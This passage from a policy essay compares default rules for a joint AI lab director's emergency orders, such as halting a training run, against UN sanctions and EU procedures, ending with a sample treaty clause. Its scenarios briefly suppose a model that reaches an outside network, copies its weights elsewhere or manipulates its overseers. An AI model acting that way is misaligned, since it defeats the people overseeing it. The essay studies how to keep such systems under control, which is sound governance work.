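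It is harder to establish whether the time limits shortened sanctions. "Sanctions tend to stick", as Boon puts it, because lifting them is as political a decision as imposing them. The Security Council's sanctions last much longer than those of regional bodies such as the African Union, which typically run for one or two years. The African Union's suspensions of members after coups have mostly lasted only a few months. But suspending a government from an organization differs from imposing an embargo to end a civil war, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

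Boon's main example, Liberia, is awkward for supporters of automatic lapse. The country was under one set of UN sanctions from 1992 to 2001, a second until 2003 and then a third, which supported that year's peace agreement. Experts judged the third set very successful. Its arms and travel bans needed regular renewal, and the Council renewed them again in December 2013, ten years after the war. Observers at the time saw little urgency to end them. The expiry date did make members review the measures, and in 2013 they reduced the expert panel's mandate and told the sanctions committee to remove people who no longer belonged on its lists. But members kept renewing the sanctions, partly because they had become a way to influence how Liberia governed itself.

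Sudan shows what can happen without a forced review. In its 2005 resolution, the Council said only that it was ready to reconsider the measures after twelve months or on a committee's advice. Opinio Juris reports that by 2014 the committee had added no names since 2006, and there was little evidence that the sanctions had helped the victims of the war. Boon recommended a sunset clause. Comparing the two countries suggests that an expiry date works well against neglect but poorly for measures that most members still find useful.

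Broader research adds little to this. Attia and Grauvogel (2022), in *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, listed the effect of design features such as expiry among the unknowns about how sanctions end. Portela (2025), in *Termination of sanctions*, concludes that the Security Council's sunset clauses have made its sanctions easier to end and have calmed fears that they would go on forever. Portela adds that the states and organisations imposing sanctions still tend to leave some measure in place after the crisis is over.

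The Security Council voted for each of these sanctions at the start, whereas no state votes on a director's order before it takes effect. Supporters of lapse can argue that this strengthens their case, because if a measure that the states adopted themselves should expire without renewed support, an official's order should too. But sanctions put most of their burden on outsiders, while a halted training run leaves the members' own expensive machines idle. Members of a joint lab would have a reason to end a halt that Security Council members rarely had with an embargo, so a director's halt would probably be less persistent than sanctions are.

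### Wider powers in return for an expiry date

An expiry date may matter most when the founders are deciding how much emergency power to give the director. Galbraith argues that governments hesitate to pass a resolution they cannot later undo. A member with doubts is more likely to let a measure through, or to accept stronger terms, if it can expect to get out later. Withdrawal clauses in treaties work the same way, by making it less risky for each state to join.

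The US Lend-Lease Act of 1941 is a closer parallel to a director's powers. It let the president sell or lend arms to other countries, but that authority would expire if both houses of Congress passed a resolution to end it. Galbraith cites the political scientist Louis Fisher, who observed that Congress was willing to delegate more discretion to the executive when it kept a "legislative veto" of this kind. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, but Congress kept using them formally and informally, which suggests that both branches thought the arrangement was worthwhile.

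In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and China and Russia came to feel that NATO had gone well beyond what they had allowed. Galbraith notes that this influenced their later votes on Syria. In *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023*, Peez and Scherzinger (2025) used a language model to classify the positions states took in 6,044 Council speeches. They date Russia's open opposition to UN sanctions to between 2011 and 2014. The Libya resolution falls in that period, but so do the start of the Syrian war and the Western sanctions on Russia over Crimea, so Libya was at most one of several causes.

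In a joint lab, member states would most likely accept a broader trigger for emergency orders in exchange for a shorter duration. A government that distrusts the director might agree to a trigger such as "credible evidence that a model is dangerous" if orders ended after seven days. If orders could last for months, it would probably want the trigger limited to a short list of observable events. A broad trigger is valuable because nobody can list in advance every way a new model might misbehave.

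Galbraith's argument, however, supports making measures easy to end, and automatic expiry is only one way to do that. The president's Lend-Lease authority continued until Congress acted to stop it or the law's own time limit ran out. Galbraith focuses mainly on clauses that let someone other than the Security Council end a resolution, like the one in the 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme that any participating state could use. A doubtful member may well prefer such a clause to a fixed expiry date, because the member can act at any time and has more influence over how others carry out the measure in the meantime. A joint lab's founders could get much the same reassurance if orders continued automatically but a small number of states could revoke them.

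An expiry date adds certainty, and no state has to take the lead in ending an order. Galbraith expects that a government that ends a measure by itself may suffer politically for it. Governments would be uncomfortable voting in public to restart a model that might be dangerous, but a halt can expire without a vote. This makes automatic lapse easier for nervous governments to accept, though it also makes it easier for them to end a halt they should have kept.

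### A director who needs votes

Automatic lapse also means that a director who needs five votes by Saturday must send the capitals evidence that will persuade them. If the halt continued automatically, the director would gain from the capitals' silence and have less reason to send more than a formal notice. Galbraith makes this point about the Security Council, arguing that people who act on its behalf and want their mandate renewed pay attention to the concerns of the members who could refuse.

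The sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Taliban show how long a measure can continue without anyone having to justify it. They had no general expiry date, and the people on the list had no adequate way to contest their inclusion. Galbraith notes that the Council corrected this slowly and only under considerable outside pressure. It set up an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, and Boon counted about thirty successful requests by 2014.

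The remedy in that case was a review body, and the sanctions still had no end date. Boon favours short terms by default but accepts that fair, continuing review could justify open-ended measures. A joint lab's treaty could likewise require the director to hand over the evaluators' full report, whether orders lapse or continue automatically. But a director can satisfy a duty to report with a thin document, and would find it harder to win five states' votes with the same document.

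How much the director must explain to win confirmation depends on who holds the votes. In Forethought's project, the director would have to convince only Washington. Five governments that trust the director might confirm a halt without reading the report. A deadline can also distort what the director tells them, since a director who fears losing the vote has a motive to present the worst case as the likely one.

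Deadlines can also make people act more drastically. Galbraith imagines a resolution that authorises force for sixty days, and suggests that the countries using force might step up their attacks to finish in time. Similarly, a director who expected to lose the confirmation vote could delete the model's weights before it took place. The order would expire on schedule, but the weights would be gone. If the states are only lending the director their authority, the treaty has to limit it to steps they can reverse, because an expiry date gives no protection against irreversible ones.

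### Delay as a refusal to consent

Critics of automatic lapse object that it rewards delay. A government that wants training to resume can stall until the halt expires by asking for another technical briefing or more time for its experts, without arguing that the model is safe. The same concern now applies to the Security Council's time-limited measures. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* warned that a divided Council would find it hard to maintain them and named the arms embargoes on South Sudan and Libya as especially vulnerable. Peez and Scherzinger find that China, which tolerated most UN sanctions in the 1990s, has opposed them more openly since about 2021, so two veto-holding members are now hostile to sanctions.

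Supporters of lapse answer that a state unwilling to confirm an order has withheld its consent and owes nobody a reason. In their view, states only lent the director authority and have no duty to extend the loan. They see the change in Russian and Chinese attitudes as an argument for expiry dates, because a measure that could not pass today should not survive merely because it passed in the 1990s. Supporters can add that stalling also works under automatic continuation. The United States could keep the embargo on Iraq without winning a vote, simply by remaining unsatisfied. If delay must favour somebody, supporters would rather it favoured those resisting an exceptional power than those using it.

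This answer is convincing for a government that has read the evaluators' report and declines to vote for the halt. It is weaker for one whose experts are still reading the report. The two undecided states in the nine-state lab have not rejected the halt, but automatic lapse counts them with the opponents. The answer fails entirely if the council never had a proper chance to vote, because then no state was asked for its consent and none has withheld it. This could happen if the chair failed to call a meeting, or if the incident that prompted the halt also knocked out the secure lines to the capitals.

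A treaty can make a lapse better reflect real refusal, and the September version of MIRI's clause partly does this. The council must vote after 24 hours without consensus, so a member cannot stall indefinitely by asking for more discussion. Only votes cast count, so abstaining helps neither side. The weak point is the two-thirds quorum, which is ten of 15 members. Six opponents could block a vote by staying away, leaving nine supporters one member short. Dropping the quorum for a second meeting would close that gap, because an order would then fail only if its supporters could not outvote the opponents who attended.

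The November version has none of these protections against delay. If the Director-General lowered the ceiling because a new training method had made smaller runs dangerous, and one of the two governments was planning such a run, that government could make the order lapse just by not responding for thirty days.

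## The case for orders that stand unless states revoke them

Under automatic continuation, a government that does not respond leaves the order in force. Supporters of this rule point out that the halted model's weights are the same on the following Saturday as on the night the evaluators raised the alarm. If the engineers have found a faulty server by then, the director can withdraw the halt, and if the director refuses, five states can revoke it. If the engineers have found nothing, the reason for stopping still applies. Boon's principle that a measure should end when the threat does is therefore a poor argument for a fixed deadline, which ends the measure whether or not the threat is over.

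An expiry date also lets people who dislike an order wait it out. Suppose a company trains the model under contract to the joint lab. If the halt will probably lapse in a week, the company can keep its engineers on standby, hand over its logs slowly and plan to restart when it lapses. If the halt has no end date, the company can restart sooner by finding out how the model reached the network and showing that it cannot happen again. But this incentive only works if the company expects the director and the council to lift the halt when they are given good evidence.

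### A council that cannot decide

A council may fail to confirm an order for reasons that have nothing to do with the order. In 2026 the Security Council went longer than ever without choosing chairs for its sanctions committees and working groups. The Council appoints no chair until all 15 members agree on the full list, according to the *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. The United States first objected to Colombia as chair of the Haiti committee, apparently because of tensions between the two countries' presidents. Colombia gave way in December 2025. China and Russia then refused any list that included a committee on Iran, because they denied that UN sanctions on Iran were back in force.

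Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August the deadlock had lasted eight months, and the ten elected members had protested publicly together with the five countries due to join the Council. The deadlock also held up unrelated work. For example, the working group on children and armed conflict had a backlog of seven country reports.

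A joint lab's members will have other disputes, perhaps over who may use the finished model or who pays for new chips. Under automatic lapse, a government could delay the vote to confirm a halt to get its way in one of these disputes, and the lab could then restart the model even though nobody had argued that it was safe.

The comparison has a limit, though, because a resolution does not need the agreement of all 15 members. In April 2026, during the deadlock, the Council still renewed its measures against oil smuggling from Libya, according to the EU's naval mission in the area, EUNAVFOR MED IRINI (2026).

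### The Mali sanctions

The Security Council's sanctions on Mali ended in 2023 although nearly every member had voted to keep them. In 2017, at the request of Mali's government, the Council had imposed a travel ban and an asset freeze on people who obstructed a peace agreement with armed groups. By August 2023 the measures covered eight Malians (Lederer, *Russia's actions at U.N. terminate Mali sanctions and panel of experts reporting*, Associated Press). A panel of experts monitored the sanctions and had criticised Wagner, a Russian mercenary company active in Mali. Both the sanctions and the panel needed regular renewal, and the military government that now ruled Mali wanted the sanctions lifted.

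On 30 August, France and the United Arab Emirates proposed renewing the travel ban, the asset freeze and the panel for another year. The United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council's Failure to Renew Travel Ban* records that 13 of the 15 members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. Russia then proposed keeping the travel ban and asset freeze for one final year and dissolving the panel. Only Russia voted for this proposal, Japan voted against it, and the other 13 members abstained. The measures ended on 31 August.

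Either draft would have kept the sanctions for a while. Fourteen members had voted for one or the other, and China's delegate supported the contents of the Russian text but abstained because he had no instructions from Beijing. All 15 governments had thus backed some extension, at least on paper, but none was adopted. Russia may have offered its draft expecting it to fail, but no member had formally proposed letting the sanctions lapse.

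The date also came at a bad time. The Emirati ambassador pointed out that UN peacekeepers were still in the second phase of their withdrawal from Mali. A joint lab's confirmation period could similarly run out while its engineers were still investigating.

Russia said the French and Emirati draft ignored the wishes of Mali's government. According to Crisis Group, Western diplomats saw the veto as retaliation against the panel, which had documented cases of sexual violence involving Wagner. Whatever its motive, Russia did not have to persuade anyone. The measures were due to expire in a day, and its ambassador warned that if the Council rejected Russia's draft there would be "no coming back" to the subject. The other members had to accept Russia's terms or lose the sanctions.

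If the sanctions on Mali had continued by default, Russia could not have ended them alone. But France, Britain or the United States could then have used the reverse veto to keep them in place indefinitely, against the wishes of the country whose government had first asked for them. In 2023 the facts favoured keeping the sanctions for the time being. Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, the three African members of the Security Council, had considered Mali's request to end them and still voted to renew.

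### Other mandates that ran out

Russia had already ended an investigation in the same way. In October and November 2017, it vetoed three drafts that would have extended the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons used to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators had blamed the Syrian government, a Russian ally, for a sarin attack. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 18 drafts on Syria that Russia has vetoed since 2011.

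The UN sanctions on North Korea allow a closer comparison of the two defaults. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed renewal. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, which Crisis Group attributes partly to a wish to avoid criticism of Russia's use of North Korean weapons in Ukraine. That month Russia also proposed an expiry date for the sanctions themselves, but the United States and its allies blocked it. The panel therefore ended while the sanctions survived, although the same governments held the same vetoes in both decisions. According to the UN Digital Library, eleven states set up a replacement monitoring group in October, more than six months after the veto.

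The Council let another power lapse in May 2026, this time without a veto. For years it had authorised states to stop and inspect ships on the high seas that they suspected of breaking the arms embargo on Libya. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) still expected a vote on renewal, but France and Greece, which were responsible for drafting the text, did not pursue renewal, and the authority expired on 25 May. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) gives Libya's opposition to renewal as one apparent reason. Most members still consider the embargo essential, and it remains in force, but the EU mission can no longer board ships on the high seas to enforce it.

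The Libyan case is weaker evidence for continuation than the others. The mission had inspected 33 suspect vessels since 2020 and seized cargo three times, and China and Russia had called it ineffective. A supporter of lapse could reasonably argue that the power was of limited use and that the expiry date ended it without a dispute. But because the power lapsed, the Council never decided publicly whether it was of limited use.

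### How often renewals fail

These lapses are not typical. In 2024 and 2025, seven sets of UN sanctions with expiry dates came up for renewal a total of 13 times, and the Council renewed them every time. Most of the deadlines and 2024 decisions are listed in the UN calendar *Reporting and mandate cycles* (2025). The table shows the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Sanctions | 2024 | 2025 |
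|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | 15–0–0 | 15–0–0 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 15–0–0 | 15–0–0 |
| Haiti | 15–0–0 | 15–0–0 |
| Libya (oil smuggling) | Not due | 14–0–1 |
| South Sudan | 9–0–6 | 9–0–6 |
| Sudan | 15–0–0 | 15–0–0 |
| Yemen | 15–0–0 | 13–0–2 |

No member voted against any of these 13 renewals, and nine were unanimous. Members could disagree and still renew. The United Nations' *Security Council Renews Sudan Sanctions Regime, Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2791 (2025)* (2025) reports that in September 2025 members argued over whether the Sudan resolution should mention sexual violence and other developments in the war, and then all 15 voted for it.

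The expert panels were renewed almost as consistently. Each of the seven sets of sanctions had a panel, as did the sanctions on the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab. All eight panels were renewed at least once in those two years and still had a mandate at the end of 2025. The only panel to lapse was a ninth, on North Korea. The Mali sanctions fall before this period and the Libyan ship inspections after it.

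The South Sudan arms embargo came closest to lapsing. Its renewal got only the minimum nine votes each year, so one more abstention would have ended it without any votes against. In 2025, China, Russia, Pakistan and the three African members abstained, according to Eastern Mirror's *UN Security Council renews sanctions against South Sudan*.

The count also leaves out what sponsors concede to win a renewal. Crisis Group reports that Russia privately threatened to veto the 2023 renewal of the Al-Shabaab sanctions unless Britain removed a brief reference to Eritrea that had been in the text every year since 2009. Eritrea had begun voting with Russia on Ukraine at the General Assembly. Agreement is also getting harder to reach. The Council adopted 84 percent of its resolutions unanimously between 2014 and 2023, but only eight of 14 in the first half of 2026, according to Security Council Report's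 *Monthly Forecast August 2026* (2026).

A joint lab's council might confirm orders less reliably than the Security Council renews sanctions. Security Council members usually know a renewal date months in advance, and the Council has already approved the measure at least once. The lab's council would have seven days to judge an order it had never seen. But its members might not have vetoes, which would make orders easier to confirm.

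If the council rarely fails to decide, the default will matter less often, but that gives the founders no reason to choose one default over the other. By the earlier calculation, a council that fails to decide one time in twenty should still let a halt continue by default if a wrongful restart would do far more harm than a few idle weeks.

### Councils without vetoes

Most of the Security Council's failures could not happen in a council that votes by majority. In the nine-state lab, support as broad as the Mali sanctions had would be more than enough to confirm an order, so the argument from deadlock is much weaker there.

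The Libyan and South Sudanese cases show that a council can still lose a measure because nobody calls a vote or because too many members abstain. The treaty can address both problems while keeping automatic lapse by putting confirmation on the agenda automatically and counting only the votes cast. Founders who choose majority voting can therefore get much of the protection of automatic continuation without adopting it.

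The argument applies fully if one government can block confirmation, as either member could in MIRI's two-member council. Washington could also block it in Forethought's project, where it would hold a majority of the votes. If halts there needed confirmation, Washington could let one expire by not voting. Under continuation, it could still end the halt alone, but it would have to vote to do so.

### Voting openly to resume training

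Supporters of automatic continuation also make an argument that does not depend on vetoes or deadlock. They say that if the lab restarts a model its own evaluators have flagged, the governments that want the restart should vote for it under their own names. Under automatic lapse, those governments can get the restart by abstaining or asking for more time, and if the model later does harm, each can say that it never voted for a restart. Under automatic continuation, five governments have to vote for the restart on the record, and each will want to read the evaluators' report first.

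An open vote also lets other states challenge the reasons given for it. Because renewing the Mali sanctions required a vote, Russia had to veto the renewal publicly and explain itself. The American ambassador could then reply that Russia's real aim was to suppress the panel's reports on Wagner. Under a rule adopted in 2022, the General Assembly must also meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. It met about Mali on 11 September. Permanent members that cast a veto do not have to speak at these debates, but Security Council Report finds that all of them have done so. No such debate followed the end of the Libyan ship inspections, because there had been no veto.

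Under this rule, governments might avoid voting for a restart even when the model is harmless, because each delegate could wait for another to propose it while the chips stand idle. A secret ballot would make the vote easier but would remove the accountability the vote is meant to provide. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety case is a better answer, because governments could point to the technical teams' evidence. The director can also withdraw a halt that proves unnecessary, so a government would have to defend a restart in public mainly when the director still thought the model dangerous.

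### Silence and consent

Opponents of continuation object that a government's silence does not mean it has agreed to keep the machines off. Its experts may still be reading the report, and it may resent being bound by an order it has not voted for.

The dispute over Iran shows how far such resentment can go. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran but included a "snapback" clause. If a participating state reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They returned under this clause in September 2025. Security Council Report says that China and Russia consider the use of the clause invalid, hold that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025, and do not consider themselves bound by them. An analyst at Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia was blocking the committee chairs in retaliation.

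A government could similarly refuse to recognise a halt it had never voted for. This would be most dangerous if some of the lab's computers were on its territory, because it could order staff there to switch them back on.

Supporters can reply that states accept the rule when they sign the treaty. The Iranian case makes this reply less convincing, since China and Russia both voted for the 2015 resolution that contained the snapback clause, yet dispute whether other states used it properly. A joint lab could reduce the risk of a similar dispute by tying emergency orders to events that anyone can check, such as a connection to the outside network.

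A better reply is that a state's silence is no more consent to a restart than to a continued halt. Under either rule, some states will have to live with a result they did not vote for, but if work restarts, those that wanted the halt may not get another chance to stop it.

### A director and a passive council

Continuation could also let a director govern by emergency order as long as the council does nothing. The director might halt one run, then bar a research team from the cluster, then restrict what visiting scientists may see. Four governments determined to revoke these orders could not do so if the other five were indifferent.

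The Security Council's unfilled chair positions show how a stopgap can last. Under a measure adopted in 2023, the Council's president takes over the chairs' duties in January if members have not agreed on a list by then. The measure did not cover later months, but members informally let each new president continue. The arrangement lasted five months in 2025 and at least eight in 2026. Presidents performed only urgent tasks, partly because they had other duties. Security Council Report adds that some members thought doing the chairs' work as usual would reduce the pressure to agree.

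A halted training run is enough to keep member states under that pressure, because they are paying for idle machines. But most governments lose little from a restriction on visiting scientists, so it could stay in force for years without anyone deciding that it should.

Supporters of continuation respond by proposing compulsory meetings and periodic reports. The treaty could require the council to meet within three days of an order and every two weeks after that, and to vote on revocation each time so that no state has to propose it. The vote matters because discussion alone may change nothing, as happened in the reviews of the Iraq embargo. In a council where five votes are enough to revoke an order, opponents would have a regular chance to do so.

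The Security Council already requires reports at fixed intervals, such as every 90 days from its Sudan sanctions committee. Reports on North Korea continued during the 2026 deadlock, with Britain briefing the Council in February and China in May. But in late May China, which then held the presidency, preferred not to circulate a report from the Iran committee, whose existence it disputes. Colombia circulated the report after taking over in June. A joint lab should therefore not leave reports or meetings to whichever government holds the chair. Its evaluators could send their findings directly to every member government, and any member could have the right to call a meeting.

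These safeguards don't help if five governments attend, read the findings and abstain every time. The treaty could therefore end an order automatically if the director fails to report on time. The director would then have to keep justifying the order even if the council never voted.

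## The case for matching the rule to the type of order

A third position sets the default separately for each type of order, according to what happens when the order ends. When a halt expires, the lab may restart the model that worried its evaluators, whereas the end of a permission, such as one that lets outside agencies use an untested model, stops the risky activity. Supporters of matching would therefore keep a halt in force until the council revokes it, and let a permission lapse unless the council confirms it. If the council could not decide, the result would usually be the one that is easier to correct later. The earlier comparison of the harm from each kind of error also supports this approach, since it favoured continuation for a halt and lapse for an order that cut off public services.

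MIRI's November draft already lets new limits lapse but keeps pauses in force, though not on this basis. It treats a lowered ceiling on training runs the same as a raised one, whereas matching the rule to the type of order would let the lowered ceiling stand and the raised one lapse.

### Five orders

Supporters of automatic lapse would apply it to all five orders in the table, because they think the director has only borrowed the states' authority. Supporters of automatic continuation would let all five stand, because any of these emergencies could outlast a deadline. For each order, the table gives the best reason each side could offer, then the default if the rule is matched to the type of order.

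| Order | What returns when it ends | Reason for lapse | Reason for continuation | Default under matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | Training of a possibly dangerous model | The states never agreed to idle the machines | Nobody may be able to undo a restart | Continuation |
| Cut a model's outside access | Its connection to networks and users | Users may depend on the model | The model could copy itself elsewhere | Continuation, unless essential services use it |
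| Suspend one member's access | That member's use of the lab's models | The other members have little reason to end the suspension | The member could copy the weights | Continuation for the weights, lapse for the rest |
| Divert computing power or money | The budget the states approved | The states control the budget | Emergency work would stop halfway | Lapse |
| Release a model for defence | The ban on using it | The states never accepted the added risk | Defenders could lose the model during an attack | Lapse |

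Disconnecting a model that is still in training is much like halting it. Nobody outside the lab depends on the model, and reconnecting it might let it send its weights elsewhere. But if hospitals in three member states use a finished model over the same kind of connection, keeping it disconnected could do as much harm as reconnecting it. The director's order might have the same wording in both cases, so the treaty would have to base the default on who uses the model.

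A suspension is harder to classify. Suppose someone using one member's credentials tries to download the weights, and the director suspends that member's access. If the suspension ends by default after a week, a second attempt might succeed, and nobody can recall stolen weights. But the suspension burdens only one state, and the other eight may even get a larger share of the machines, so the suspended state could struggle to collect five votes for revocation. The treaty could split the order. The block on the weights would stand until the council revokes it, while ordinary use of finished models would return after seven days unless the council confirms the suspension.

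Orders that divert resources are simpler. If the director moves a third of the chips from a medical project to the search for a security flaw, and the order lapses, the medical project gets its chips back and the search slows down. The delay could do harm, but the council can approve another diversion the following week. When an order diverts money, an expiry date protects only what the director has not yet spent, so the treaty also needs a spending limit.

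During a cyberattack on the members' power grids, the director might release a model that can find and repair the flaws to the members' security agencies before its safety review is complete. If the agencies use the model through the lab's servers, the lab can cut off access when the order lapses. But agencies that receive the weights will still have copies after the order lapses, so a director acting alone should be able to grant access only through the servers. Even then, a lapse during the attack could do more harm than the model would. Supporters of matching can reply that governments under attack have a strong reason to vote on time, though they may be unable to do so if the attack has also cut their communications.

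### Several defaults in EU law

EU law already contains several defaults for urgent measures. The European Commission adopts many of the detailed rules needed to apply EU laws, and committees of member-state representatives supervise it under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). Under Article 8, a law can allow the Commission to adopt an urgent measure that applies immediately. The Commission must submit the measure to the relevant committee within 14 days. If the committee gives a negative opinion on one of the more important types of measure, the Commission must repeal it immediately. Otherwise the measure can last up to six months, unless the underlying law sets a different period.

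A negative opinion requires a qualified majority of at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so if the committee splits, the measure stays in force until it expires. Article 8 does not allow a positive opinion to extend the measure, so the Commission would presumably have to adopt a new one through an ordinary procedure.

Article 7 of the same regulation has no time limit. It lets the Commission adopt a measure that the committee has rejected if delay would seriously disrupt agricultural markets or endanger the EU's financial interests. The Commission must immediately send the measure to an appeal committee, which also represents the member states, and must repeal it if that committee delivers a negative opinion. If the appeal committee reaches no opinion, the measure stays in force.

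States rarely use their power to reject. A European Commission report on the committees' work (2016) found that well over 90 percent of opinions were positive and hardly any were negative. Deadlock is more common in the disputes that reach the appeal committee. Another Commission report (available on Parltrack) shows that the appeal committee considered 12 draft measures in 2018 and reached no opinion on any of them, and that the Commission went ahead with 11. These were drafts rather than urgent measures already in force, but in each case the states' failure to decide left the choice to the Commission.

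A different procedure covers delegated acts, with which the Commission supplements or amends the less essential parts of a law. An ordinary delegated act takes effect only after the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, have had time to object, normally two months. The three institutions also agreed on an urgency procedure (Council of the EU, 2015). An urgent act takes effect without delay and stays in force unless Parliament or the Council objects in time, in which case the Commission must repeal it immediately. The Commission may use this procedure only in exceptional cases, such as threats to health or safety, and must give its reasons. If it adopts an urgent act during the Christmas or summer break, the act applies at once, but the period for objections starts only after the break.

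Some laws use a slightly different version. Under *Chapter VI General Provisions*, part of an EU regulation still on the British government's legislation website, the objection itself ends the act without the Commission having to repeal it. A joint lab's founders might prefer this wording, since a director who must repeal an order can also delay doing so.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets a single country act first, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. When a national market surveillance authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the rules, it gives the operator at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw the system. If the operator does not, the authority restricts or bans the system on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified and stays in force if neither the Commission nor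 another country's authority objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. The other authorities must then restrict the system on their markets as well.

An objection starts the review described on the European Commission's *Article 81* page, but it does not end the measure. The Commission has six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice, to decide whether the measure is justified. If it decides against the measure, the country must withdraw it. Article 81 does not cover a missed deadline, but the measure presumably stays in force, since only a negative decision creates the duty to withdraw it.

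| Measure | Who issues it | Who can stop it | If nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent measure under Article 8 | Commission | Committee of member states, by qualified majority | It normally ends within six months |
| Exceptional measure under Article 7 | Commission | Appeal committee, by qualified majority | It stays in force |
| Urgent delegated act | Commission | Parliament or the Council | It stays in force |
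| National restriction under the AI Act | One country's authority | Commission, after a review | It stays in force and extends to other countries |

Both AI Act articles remain in place after the amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). But the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, so the products most like a joint lab's are largely outside the national procedure. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before banning such a system there, but the amended article gives the authority no period in which to object. The national procedure is also nearly untested, because most duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August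 2028.

These procedures regulate companies and markets under the supervision of established courts, which a joint lab might not have. They also show only that several defaults can coexist, because most of these defaults do not depend on what situation returns when a measure ends. Under Article 8, for example, a ban on contaminated food and a permission to sell an unusual product could have the same six-month limit.

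The EU's freeze on the Russian central bank's assets comes closer to matching the rule to the type of order. Until December 2025 it depended on sanctions that the member states had to renew unanimously every six months, so one government could have released the assets by refusing. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025) then froze them under a power meant for economic emergencies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that this freeze needed only a qualified majority to adopt and needs no vote every six months. It can last as long as the economic risk does, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). A lapse could have been irreversible, as restarting a dangerous model could be, because the bank could have moved its assets out of the EU and a later vote could not have brought them back.

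### Combining the two rules

Founders can also combine continuation and lapse in a single order, most simply by having it continue for a short period and then lapse, as in Article 8. If the period is thirty days, the order stands until then unless five of the nine states revoke it, and expires on the thirtieth day unless five have confirmed it. This could suit a diversion of computing power to urgent work that takes longer than a week. For a halt, it only postpones the problem, because a divided council would let training resume on day thirty instead of day seven even if the engineers still could not explain how the model reached the network.

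Alternatively, an unconfirmed order can become narrower at the deadline. The lab might resume training, but only on machines with no outside connection, until the council revoked that restriction. The Russian asset freeze has a similar fallback. Mayer Brown notes that the freeze's own reporting duties apply only if the reporting duties under the wider sanctions cease to apply, so the freeze and the duty to report would both continue after the sanctions ended.

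The narrower restriction has to be very effective to be better than a continued halt. Suppose the losses are 100 for restarting a dangerous model and 10 for idling a harmless one, as before, and either case is equally likely to go undecided. If running a harmless model in isolation reduces the loss from 10 to 3, the isolated restart is better only if a dangerous model would cause a loss below 7, so isolation would have to prevent more than 93 percent of the damage.

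A panel of three experts, whom the states would appoint in advance, could also confirm an order provisionally while the council is still deciding. The panel would have perhaps two days to read the evaluators' report and vote. Two votes would keep the order in force until the council decided or a fixed date passed. With fewer than two, the order would end or narrow in scope. Unlike Christoph's three officials, this panel would vote only after the machines had stopped.

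A dispute over who pays for new chips is less likely to deadlock three experts than nine governments. But when the council is deadlocked, the decision passes to people the states cannot instruct, and a government on the losing side might not accept a two-to-one vote. The states would also have to agree on the experts beforehand, and the Security Council's long failure to choose committee chairs suggests this could be slow.

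### A sample clause

The following clause combines these designs for a training halt and uses plain lapse for permissions and diversions. Access cuts and suspensions would need their own paragraphs.

> 1. An order that stops a training run stays in force for thirty days unless the council revokes it. Each confirmation adds thirty days.
> 2. If the council has not decided by the end of this period, a panel of three experts appointed in advance by the council may extend the halt once by thirty days. If the panel does not extend the halt, or when the extension ends, the lab may resume the run only on machines that the panel has found to have no outside connection. This restriction stands until the council revokes it.
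> 3. An order that permits an activity, or that moves computing power or money, expires after seven days unless the council confirms it.
> 4. If an order has several effects, the relevant paragraph applies to each.

Suppose the halt is justified and the council splits as before on the first Wednesday, four to three with two abstentions. On the tenth day, engineers discover that the model exploited a flaw in the maintenance software. The halt is still in force under the sample clause, whereas a seven-day lapse would have allowed the lab to restart the run by then with the flaw still open. The two undecided governments read the findings and join the four supporters, and the council confirms the halt until day sixty. The director can withdraw it sooner if the engineers close the flaw and the evaluators are satisfied.

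If a badly configured server caused the connection and the model did nothing, the director can withdraw the halt as soon as the engineers find out. If the director refuses, five states can revoke it at their first meeting. The clause works less well if only four governments want to restart the model and the other five do not care enough to vote. The chips then sit idle for thirty days, or for sixty if the panel sides with the director, before training resumes in isolation. Under lapse the halt would last only seven days, though under pure continuation it might never end.

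In a deadlocked council, the states might repeat their four–three split at every meeting while the engineers still have no explanation. On day thirty the panel votes two to one to extend the halt. On day sixty it inspects the cluster. If it finds an outside connection, the run stays off. Otherwise the lab may resume training in isolation, and the restriction remains until five states lift it. Some danger remains, because a model that can manipulate its overseers, as Hastings-Woodhouse fears, does not need a network to do so. Founders who take this risk seriously could remove the isolated restart and keep the full halt until the council acts, though the shutdown might then last much longer.

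### Mislabelled and endless halts

Critics of matching expect the director to label every order a halt, because halts last longest. Suppose the director wants to give a medical project's chips to a favoured team. A transfer order would expire after seven days, so the director declares the medical model dangerous, halts it and lets the team use the idle chips. Under paragraph 4 of the sample clause, the halt lasts, but the team loses the chips after seven days unless the council approves the transfer.

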